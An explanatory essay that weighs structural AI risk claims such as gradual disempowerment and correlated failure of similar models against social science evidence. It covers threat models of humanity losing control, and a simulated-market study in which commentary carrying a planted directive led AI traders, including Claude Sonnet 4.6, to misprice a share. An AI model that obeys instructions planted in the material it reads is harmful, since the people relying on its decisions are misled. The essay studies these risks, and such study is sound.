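# Which AI Safety Priorities on Structural Risk Would Survive Full Engagement with Social Science

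## Structural risk from AI and the social science said to be missing

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Its researchers have mostly discussed harm from people who use AI to do damage and from AI systems that behave in ways their designers never intended. Some researchers add a third source of harm, structural risk, which arises from how a technology changes incentives, institutions and relations of power rather than from any single accident or misuse. A few of them think such changes could end in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive.

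Warnings of this kind are claims about how firms compete, how states treat their citizens and how organizations fail. Sociologists, political scientists, economists and industrial accident researchers have studied those questions for decades. Critics say AI safety researchers have drawn on very little of that work. The criticism matters because that work might confirm some of the warnings and refute others.

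### What makes a risk structural

The definition of structural risk goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, two researchers connected with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they objected that the usual talk of accidents and misuse looks only at the last step before a harm, when a person abused a system or the system went wrong. They proposed a test that imagines one agent behaving differently. If a less malicious user or a more careful engineer would have made the harm much less likely, the case is one of misuse or accident. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause lies in the structure of the situation.

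Nuclear deterrence gives a clear example. A state deters attack by being able to strike back after being hit first. If AI made missiles and submarines much easier to track, even a government with purely defensive aims could fear losing its weapons in a first strike, and in a crisis it would have a reason to escalate before its rival did. The AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even though it worked as intended, nobody misused it, and it need not play any part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

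Social structure also influences AI. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. An accident can therefore have structural causes. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, later built on this idea by sorting structural risks into those that begin in social conditions, those that begin in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops.

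Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that AI policy needed social scientists and historians, who study how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone wanting it. They added that social scientists, with exceptions mostly in economics, had been slow to take an interest in AI. One of their own examples, the outbreak of war in 1914, shows why the help would be useful. According to a well-known reading, interlocking railway timetables forced Europe's governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization. They acknowledged that historians and political scientists still argue about how much the railways mattered.

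### Gradual disempowerment and accumulating risk

Six years later, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious argument about structural risk in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power and without a sudden jump in what AI can do. They use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and states as well as to AI. Their argument has six claims.

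1. People influence large societal systems, chiefly the economy, culture and the state, and those systems shape people's future in turn. At present the systems are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, and this dependence ties them to human interests implicitly. The tie is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.
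3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one makes the others worse. Economic power, for example, can buy influence over regulation, which brings more economic power.
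6. If misalignment grows across the systems together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. Kulveit and colleagues cite American figures showing that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and that payment for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People can buy what they want mainly because someone pays them to work. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI removes that need, citizens lose much of the protection it gave them, even in a country that still holds elections.

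Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to restrain another can just move the problem. If a state taxed the profits of AI and handed out the proceeds, citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Evidence for relative disempowerment would not by itself be evidence for absolute disempowerment, so the sixth claim needs more support than the five before it.

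Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, had already described a related path, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses build up and interact. They wear down the resilience of economic, political and military systems until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Most writing on existential risk from AI instead assumes a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which traces how disturbances spread through networks such as power grids and financial markets. The outcome also differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which systems may go on running smoothly after people have ceased to matter to them.

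### The charge of thin engagement

Critics say in several ways that AI safety research neglects social science. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of past technological disasters, argues that most of this research tries to improve models or adds audits and documentation of unproven value, and that it overlooks what systems safety specialists have long known about organizations, incentives and culture. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, calls it "ahistorical" to treat AI as an outlier among hazardous technologies such as aviation and nuclear power. Other critics target the warnings about structural risk themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, critiques the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios.

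If the charge is that citations are missing, it fails against Kulveit and colleagues. They cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens for the idea that people make social systems, which in turn shape people's lives. They take from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly the thesis that states grew more responsive because they needed their subjects' labour, taxes and military service, and from the political scientist Margaret Levi the point that governments collect taxes largely through voluntary compliance. Their account of culture follows Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who treat ideas and practices as variants that compete and spread, much as biological traits do. They also use the example of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend little on taxing their citizens. They write that the problem will probably need economics, political science, sociology, anthropology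 and institutional theory.

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, one of the co-authors, asked other researchers for this kind of help. Douglas wanted studies of historical parallels, such as how the printing press shifted power, and of when property rights and similar foundations of society had become unstable. Existing models, Douglas complained, tend to take property rights as given. The request shows goodwill towards social science, but it also shows that the thesis was put forward before much of the historical testing had been done.

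The paper makes good use of research on how states formed, but little use of research on accidents and automated workplaces. Its reference list contains nothing by Charles Perrow, the sociologist of accidents in complex systems; Lisanne Bainbridge, the psychologist who described how automation can leave people badly placed to take over; or Daron Acemoglu, an economist of automation and political institutions.

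Citing a theory is also different from testing a claim against it. The comparison with rentier states rests on a single volume from 1987. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states provided public education because they depended on their citizens, and they cite an article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan whose title refers to "violent origins" of public school systems and to the question of whether the schools offered education or indoctrination. If governments built schools to make people obedient, dependence on the population may well explain the schools. But the argument also needs the schools to have served the population's interests, which does not follow.

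Two literature reviews test the charge on a larger scale. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that linked AI to existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction, or "rogue" and uncontrollable systems. Of the 233 results, they kept 81 after removing 45 duplicates and the papers that did not centre on the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper against a common coding sheet. They found that almost none of the papers discussed material, institutional or economic conditions. Most writers presented AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues see this as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. Few papers used insights from the humanities and social sciences. One exception they name, an article by Leggett on corporations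 as machines for earning a return on capital, also appears in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

This is good evidence about writing on rogue AI and weaker evidence about structural risk. Bareis and colleagues ran their search on 27 September 2024, four months before Kulveit and colleagues published, and their search terms favour stories of machines escaping control. They searched only the two databases, although much of the debate takes place in blogs and books, and they noted that critics seem to publish elsewhere. They also give no count to support the word "scarce".

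The other review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), compares AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination, intrusive data collection and poor working conditions. It covers 1,770 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences since 2018 and 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025. Of the safety papers, 383 came from an earlier review and the rest from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to compare the vocabulary of the titles and abstracts and to measure how similar the two sets were from year to year. One of them then labelled each paper with up to three types of risk and up to three remedies.

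Participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to study or design it, were common in ethics research but almost completely absent from safety research. Ethics researchers also examined AI's present effects on labour and the environment in much more detail, while safety researchers tended to focus on scenarios set after human-level AI. Both groups worried about weak governance, unreliable benchmarks and opaque systems. In the safety papers, accumulating systemic risk was among the most frequent concerns categorised as poor monitoring. Safety abstracts came to resemble ethics abstracts more closely over time, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may explain some of the recent convergence.

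All this bears on social science only indirectly, because AI ethics is a different field from sociology or political science, and many of its papers are technical work on measures of fairness. Abstracts seldom show which literature a paper draws on, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not analyse citations. They warn that researchers in separate fields can "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing each other, but they did not measure how often this happens. They also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring in social science, so the real gap may be smaller than the one they found.

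Part of the explanation may be practical. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research that collects data directly from people. Respondents across disciplines valued such research more than they practised it, and technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least. Respondents ranked lack of time and money as the biggest obstacles. One interviewee put the cost of an abandoned experiment at 300,000 dollars, while another thought a computational paper cost less than 1,000. Respondents also saw less advantage in studying people when a harm lay in the future, and most structural warnings concern future harms. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so their sample probably favours such research more than the field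 as a whole.

The charge that social science is missing therefore holds for much of the older writing on rogue AI. A narrower criticism is fairer to people who warn about structural risk. They borrow from social science selectively and seldom ask how well the theories they borrow have stood up.

### Three meanings of speed

Writers on structural risk often say that AI will move too fast for people. They can mean how fast machines act, how fast people delegate decisions or tasks to automated systems, or how fast institutions adapt. Kulveit and colleagues use all three senses within a few pages on the economy. They write that financial markets might move too quickly for human participants, that firms that keep strict human oversight might lose out to firms that cede control to AI, and that AI development might outstrip regulators' capacity to adjust.

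An AI system can act quickly but be adopted slowly, or the reverse. A trading program might act within microseconds at a firm that took twenty years to trust it, while a program that needs all night to sort benefit claims might spread to every welfare office in a country within a year. Regulators could be late in both cases or in neither. The remedies also differ. A compulsory pause in trading slows the programs but doesn't change how quickly firms delegate decisions to them.

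They can also drive one another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". In that case, the speed of one side's machines gives the other side a reason to delegate decisions to machines too. That speed doesn't determine whether the other side must delegate, which depends on politics and military organizations.

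Six warnings recur in this literature, and different research is relevant to each. Many automated systems might fail at the same time or in the same way because they share a component, training data or information (correlated failure). Machines might act faster than anyone can intervene. Human review might weaken as people delegate more decisions. States and economies might stop needing people's work, and then stop serving people. AI might persuade people on such a scale that public judgement fails. Competition and a passive public might leave nobody able to stop any of this.

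## When a conclusion counts as strengthened, unchanged, narrowed or overturned

Each of these six warnings can contain three statements: a claim that a risk exists, a ranking of that risk above others that also need attention, and a proposed remedy. Evidence against one often leaves the other two unaffected, yet critics and defenders tend to argue as if all three must be accepted or rejected together.

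Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make all three claims. They argue that AI could shrink the wage taxes that governments depend on, lower living standards and leave states with little reason to look after their citizens. On rank, they write that risks to the future of work may be more urgent than the risks from AI's growing capabilities, which have had most of the attention. As a remedy, they want researchers to study a token tax, which is a surcharge on the use of AI models. Companies already bill for that use by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. If economists found that companies could escape the tax by running models on their own machines, a problem the paper lists as unsolved, the remedy would look worse, but wages and tax revenue would be in as much danger as before. Likewise, proof that AI threatens wages would not show that a token tax works better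 than a higher corporation tax.

Readers can also mistake a criticism of a claim about a risk for a criticism of the priority given to that risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process, such as a public backlash. It argues that this makes their scenarios less plausible, though it accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Even if the objection is right, the risk might still deserve effort before any other, depending on what the other risks are and how much the effort would help.

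### Four verdicts on a claim

Social science can strengthen a claim, leave it unchanged, narrow it or overturn it. An invented example is the warning that AI translation will lead pupils to give up foreign languages, and that countries will misunderstand each other more often as a result.

- Evidence strengthens a claim if it makes a doubtful premise more probable under conditions like those the claim is about. Several good studies might find that pupils dropped languages soon after their schools bought translation software, while pupils in similar schools without the software did not.
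- Evidence leaves a claim unchanged if it has no bearing on any premise, or if good evidence points both ways about equally. Research on how calculators affected arithmetic would probably leave the translation warning where it was. A weak claim that comes through unchanged is still weak.
- Evidence narrows a claim if it supports only a lesser version, with fewer cases, a smaller effect or a lower probability. Pupils might drop the languages they were learning for work but keep the ones their grandparents speak.
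- Evidence overturns a claim if it leaves almost no chance that a premise the claim needs is true. Enrolment in language classes might rise wherever the software spread, because pupils could now make friends abroad.

The standard for overturning a claim is high because people who warn of a catastrophe usually say that it might happen, and a one in ten chance of catastrophe is serious. Doubt about a premise therefore narrows such a warning, and only something close to disproof overturns it. Refuting one argument for a warning also doesn't overturn it if another argument leads to the same conclusion.

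By these definitions, the criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* would narrow the gradual disempowerment thesis if people did resist in the ways the paper describes. Its historical analogies are weak evidence that they would, because the paper uses them mainly to illustrate recurring patterns.

### How a finding changes a priority

A useful way to rank two concerns is to compare what the same amount of extra effort would achieve on each. A simple estimate multiplies the probability of the harm, its size, and the reducible share, which is the fraction of the risk that the extra effort would remove.

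value of extra effort = probability × harm × reducible share

Research can change our estimates of how likely a crisis is, how much harm it would do, and what share of the risk can be reduced. Historians might show that a kind of crisis is rarer than people thought. Economists might find that such crises do more lasting damage. A trial might show that a cheap safeguard works, so more of the risk can be reduced.

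The reducible share also depends on how much work other people already do. People tend to do the easiest useful work first, and one more person adds proportionally less to a large field. A researcher who joins a field of ten increases its effort by 10 percent, while one who joins a field of a thousand increases it by 0.1 percent. If each 1 percent of extra effort removed the same share of the risk in both fields, the researcher in the smaller field would remove a share a hundred times as large.

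In an invented example, concern B is at first worth twice as much extra effort as concern A. Then some researchers find that B is half as likely as people had thought, and others find that a safeguard against A works twice as well.

| | Probability | Harm | Reducible share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before the findings | 0.10 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| B before the findings | 0.20 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
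| A after the findings | 0.10 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| B after the findings | 0.10 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The order of A and B has reversed, although nobody has refuted either claim. The evidence narrowed the claim about B, which is now less probable. The claim about A is unchanged, since it concerned only the remedy. Either finding alone would have produced a tie.

Nobody has figures this good for real structural risks. The reducible share is especially hard to estimate, and a twofold error in it matters as much as a twofold error in the probability. Two people can therefore agree about how likely and how bad a risk is, and still rank it differently because one of them thinks nothing can be done about it.

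### Findings from societies that need people

External validity is whether a finding from one setting holds in another. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly 2021) distinguishes generalizing, which is drawing conclusions about the population the sample came from, from transporting, which is drawing conclusions about a different population. Conclusions about advanced AI are transported, because researchers have studied past and present societies and want to know about future ones.

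Findley and colleagues also break down the effect that a study measures into the true effect in the population of interest plus four possible errors. Two arise inside the study, when the groups that researchers compare differed from the start or respond differently to the same treatment. The other two arise when the people in the study differ from the people of interest, or when researchers measured something other than what they care about. A perfect experiment removes only the first two errors. The error from studying different people disappears if the study includes everyone of interest, which is impossible for a future society, or if the average effect would be the same for the people left out.

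People disagree about whether the effect would be the same with AI. Many findings about how employers, armies and governments treat people come from societies that needed those people as workers, soldiers or voters. Suppose research showed that strikes reliably win higher wages. This would not refute the warning that people will lose influence, because a strike works by withholding labour that an employer needs, and the warning is about a time when employers no longer need it. The research would not support the warning either, because it would leave open whether people would find some other source of influence once that need had gone.

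Cases in which governments' need for their citizens varied are more useful. If governments treated citizens worse whenever they needed them less, the warning would gain some support, but extending the pattern to a government that didn't need its citizens at all would still be a guess.

Social scientists disagree about how much past findings can help with a fast-changing future. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls this the problem of temporal validity and argues that knowledge can go out of date quickly when its subject changes quickly, as politics has with the internet. A reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, calls Munger's conclusions too pessimistic and recommends more use of theories about individual behaviour and knowledge of particular cases. Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, also treat causal mechanisms as what can carry over between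 places and times. On this view, how often something happened matters less than what caused it and whether the same cause would still operate.

During the first industrial revolution, from about 1790 to 1830, real wages stagnated while output per worker rose quickly. Irwin and colleagues cite this period, known as Engels' Pause, as a warning about AI. Power looms displaced hand-weavers, who didn't have the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains, though workers eventually found jobs in the new factories. Wages recovered because the factories needed workers, so the recovery isn't evidence that wages would recover from AI if machines did the new jobs as well. The pause does support the claim that workers can go forty years without sharing in economic growth even while employers need them. That is narrower than the claim that people would lose their influence for good, which the pause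 can't support because it ended.

The cause of the pause may apply to AI better than its length does. Irwin and colleagues draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology brings broad prosperity only if it raises what an additional worker can produce and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. AI that replaced workers altogether could remove both conditions.

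A closer parallel would be a case where technology did remove a need for people. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), which covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, links the rise of mass armies to railways and the decline of those armies to long-range precision weapons. Great powers came to need fewer soldiers, but they still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers. Even if citizens kept their rights through that change, they might not keep them once they were no longer needed as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

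### Choosing the convenient study

One objection to the whole exercise is that social scientists disagree so much that anyone can find research to confirm a view they already hold. For example, Irwin and colleagues present the resource curse, the idea that oil wealth harms a country's people and politics, as an established fact. But Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that credible studies of oil and democracy have variously found harm, no effect and even a benefit.

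People can cite selectively in good faith. In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report a talk in which the researcher Shazeda Ahmed described AI safety as a community with its own terminology, source texts and claims to knowledge. Members of such a community might cite the few outside works that their colleagues already cite.

Even a single dataset can yield many different results to choose from. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau found that the researchers' previously stated views on immigration helped to predict their results. Among estimates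 from anti-immigration teams, 11.9 percent were negative and statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance alone, compared with 2.8 percent among those from pro-immigration teams.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these results but attributed them partly to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. When they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was such an error and stand by their conclusions. The role of ideology is therefore unsettled, but the estimates vary enough that a selective reader has many to choose from.

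The best reply to the objection is to rely less on single studies. Systematic reviews gather all the studies that meet a stated rule, so the reviewer can't leave out the awkward ones. Replications address the same question with new data. In adversarial exchanges, opponents check each other's work. The exchange over ideology showed which coding and weighting decisions the result may depend on, though it didn't settle the question.

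*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers, using methods that other researchers had reviewed in advance. About 49 percent of the papers replicated by the most common test, a statistically significant result with the same pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Success rates ranged from 29 to 75 percent across thirteen tests, so anyone who relies on a replication should say beforehand which test will count.

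This doesn't mean that half of social science is false, because the replicators selected only positive findings, some of which would look weaker on a second try by chance alone, and a replication can itself miss a real effect. Reanalyses of existing data also agreed with the original papers more often than replications did. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five independent analysts re-examined the data behind each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion in 74 percent of their analyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24 percent, and found the opposite in 2 percent.

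A systematic review can mislead if journals publish mostly positive results. When the replicators searched 200 papers for every reported claim, they found that about 90 percent of the claims were statistically significant. Replication doesn't establish external validity either. A finding that researchers have repeated ten times in societies that need workers may not hold in societies that don't.

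### A comparison nobody can observe

Another objection is that nobody can observe what AI safety researchers would have concluded if they had engaged fully with social science. Experimenters can estimate what would have happened to one group by randomly assigning people to another and comparing the two, but there is only one field of AI safety. The warnings can't be checked against the future they describe either, since, as Findley and colleagues note, nobody can verify a conclusion about the future at the time of a study. A verdict could then become a matter of taste that no evidence could change.

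The reply is to state in advance what evidence would change each verdict. For example, Engel's Pause leaves unchanged the claim that people would permanently lose economic influence if AI did nearly all paid work. Lower wages in a few occupations shouldn't strengthen that claim, because the workers might find other jobs. The claim would be stronger if governments repeatedly turned against people without capital in countries where wages had become a much smaller part of national income. It would be narrower if this happened only where voters already had little power. It would be nearly overturned if people in many kinds of state kept their influence for decades after their work had stopped mattering.

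Waiting for evidence of that last kind would be dangerous, because the warning is about a loss that might be irreversible. Earlier and weaker evidence therefore has to count to some degree, and both sides should say in advance how much.

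## Failures shared by many automated systems

Correlated failure is dangerous mainly because systems that fail together can't back each other up. If one hospital's computers go down, ambulances can take patients to another. That doesn't work if every hospital in the region runs the same software and it crashes everywhere at once.

Much of the worry about AI concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "monoculture collapse" among six ways in which a single organization's AI agents can fail together. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider society as a whole and distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several similar models.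 A bank with two models can switch to the second if the first crashes, but the second doesn't protect it against a mistake that both models make.

The argument has four premises.

1. Many organizations adopt the same AI system or similar ones.
2. Similar systems tend to make the same mistakes.
3. Shared mistakes don't cancel out when people combine the outputs of several systems, or use one system to back up another.
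4. Society relies on mistakes cancelling out. Markets pool the opinions of many traders, patients get second opinions, and someone whom one bank turns down can try the next.

If all four are true, a society could replace people and older software with AI that is more reliable in each job, and still become more likely to suffer a very large failure.

### Why adding systems doesn't remove a shared error

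Suppose N AI systems each estimate a share's value, and the market price follows the average of their estimates. Each system's errors average zero over time and have variance σ² (the average squared error). The average correlation between two systems' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

The variance of the average error is the expected value of the squared sum of the N errors, divided by N². The squared sum contains N squared errors, which average σ² each, and N(N − 1) products of two different systems' errors, which average ρσ² each.

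variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The part (1 − ρ)σ²/N comes from mistakes peculiar to each system, and it shrinks as N grows. The part ρσ² comes from mistakes that the systems share and doesn't depend on N, so adding systems can't reduce the total below ρσ².

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured a variance of 0.021 for a single AI model's trading behaviour and a floor of 0.010 for the average of many models, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. With ten such models, the variance of the average is about 0.011, compared with 0.0021 if their errors were independent.

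| Number of systems | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0112 |
| 100 | 0.00021 | 0.0102 |
| 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0101 |

At this correlation, a thousand systems are together about as accurate as two independent ones.

Correlated failures affect backups more than they affect averages. If two systems each fail in 1 percent of cases and their failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 case in 10,000. If their failures have a correlation of 0.48, both fail in about 1 case in 200.

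The formula leaves out any error that is always in the same direction. If every system overvalues shares by 5 percent, their average valuation is 5 percent too high however many systems there are.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of errors across such models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It uses results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, it measures how often both gave the same wrong answer, counting only the questions both got wrong.

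When two models on the leaderboard with 349 models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time on average, against about 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

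Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison because some wrong answers would tempt independent test-takers too, and because test-setters make mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. Flaws in the test caused some of this agreement.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a better standard, which accounts for how tempting each question's wrong answers are. They compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and, for each pair, estimated this temptation from the other 36 models. They also measured how differently the models wrote by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum,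 shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote most differently. Models therefore share errors beyond what tempting answers explain, but the excess is much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

Evidence from more realistic work is thinner. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The models' departures from the human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. Some of this correlation is probably an artefact, because if the human rater misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would show the same "error".

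Unlike the leaderboards, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people. In its experiment, 301 Americans and 16 models answered twelve open requests, such as to name a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match an unseen partner or differ from one, and the people among them could earn a bonus for succeeding. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

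| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 9% |

People were much better than the models at avoiding each other's answers. Models varied widely, though. When they were supposed to give different answers, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11 percent of the time and two copies of Gemma3-27B matched 93 percent of the time. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better on average.

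These questions have no wrong answers, so Ballestero and colleagues measured similarity rather than failure. But drivers choosing a route and investors trying to sell benefit simply from choosing differently from one another, and in those situations the models would probably make more similar choices than people do.

### A simulated market of AI traders

Ross and colleagues tested whether AI traders behave alike and what happens to a market when they do. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They then subtracted the part of each model's trading that responded to the price gap and compared the remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

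The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more strongly this remaining behaviour correlated. Capability explained much of the difference between pairs, whether measured by a test of general knowledge and reasoning or by users' preferences. Having the same provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more companies doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

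That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Their appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven contains only three pairs with a common provider, too few to show that providers don't matter. Kim and colleagues, with far more pairs, found that models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards, by about 7 percentage points on one and 2 on the other. The effect is real but small compared with the overall agreement of 42 and 60 percent.

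The behaviour that the price gap doesn't explain isn't all error either. If every model sensibly buys less when volatility is high, that counts as correlated behaviour. Better models may also respond less randomly, which would raise the correlation without making their judgement worse. The floor depends on the variance σ² as well as the correlation ρ, and Ross and colleagues accept that more capable models might have a smaller variance. Their finding that the correlation rises with capability therefore doesn't show that the floor rises too.

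Their second experiment simulated a market in one share for 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. AI traders traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. As the proportion of AI traders rose, the price followed the true value more closely. This held for all three models they tried. The AI traders had accurate information, so acting alike helped them correct the price faster.

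In the third experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every AI trader eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When AI traders filled the market, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than with noise traders alone. Only 42 percent of orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model by their measures, moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent when the commentary was harmless.

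A simulation of this kind shows that shared misinformation can turn useful agreement into a shared mistake. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen, because Ross and colleagues ran only three trials of each condition, and the market had a single share, no competing sources of news and only one AI model at a time. The commentary also included a directive for the traders to use the lower estimate, which makes it closer to a planted instruction than to a false rumour. The noise traders couldn't read it, so the experiment doesn't show whether human traders would also have been fooled.

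The missing comparison with people matters because correlated failure is a reason to prefer people only if AI's higher correlation outweighs its smaller errors. Suppose human traders' errors are larger than AI's but less correlated, with a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.2. Their floor is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010, the same as the AI models'. Replacing every person in a large market with AI would then leave the price about as accurate as before.

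### Why organizations end up alike

Shared errors matter on a large scale only if many organizations choose similar systems, and sociologists have a well-developed account of why they might. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become similar because they yield to pressure from governments and others they depend on, imitate apparently successful rivals when unsure what to do, and hire managers with the same professional training. A practice can spread in these ways even if it works no better than the alternatives.

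The account fits AI well, because few buyers can judge the systems for themselves. A hospital board may choose what a famous hospital chose, and a regulator that approves only a few models may push every hospital towards them. But *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan's classic from the same tradition, argued that organizations often adopt a practice for appearances and go on working as before. Two banks with the same AI model may therefore still lend to different people, at least while their staff are free to ignore it.

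Decision-makers can end up using the same system even when each chooses well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank candidates with its own method or with a slightly more accurate algorithm available to both. In some cases, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people on average if both used their own methods, because two separate methods contain more information than one.

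Finance has a longer history with this problem. Wolf Wagner argued in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010) that a bank that spreads its investments is less likely to fail on its own, but banks that all spread them the same way own the same assets, so they are more likely to fail together. In the capability paradox that Ross and colleagues describe, each institution likewise becomes safer while the system as a whole may become more fragile.

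Research on herding explains a different kind of agreement. In a model by Abhijit Banerjee and other economists from the early 1990s, people choose one after another, and each person has one private hint and sees the earlier choices. If the first two people choose the same thing, the third may sensibly follow them even if their own hint points the other way. Everyone after that does the same, so their hints don't affect what the group chooses. If each hint is right two times in three, the first two are both wrong one time in nine, and everyone after them can then repeat the mistake.

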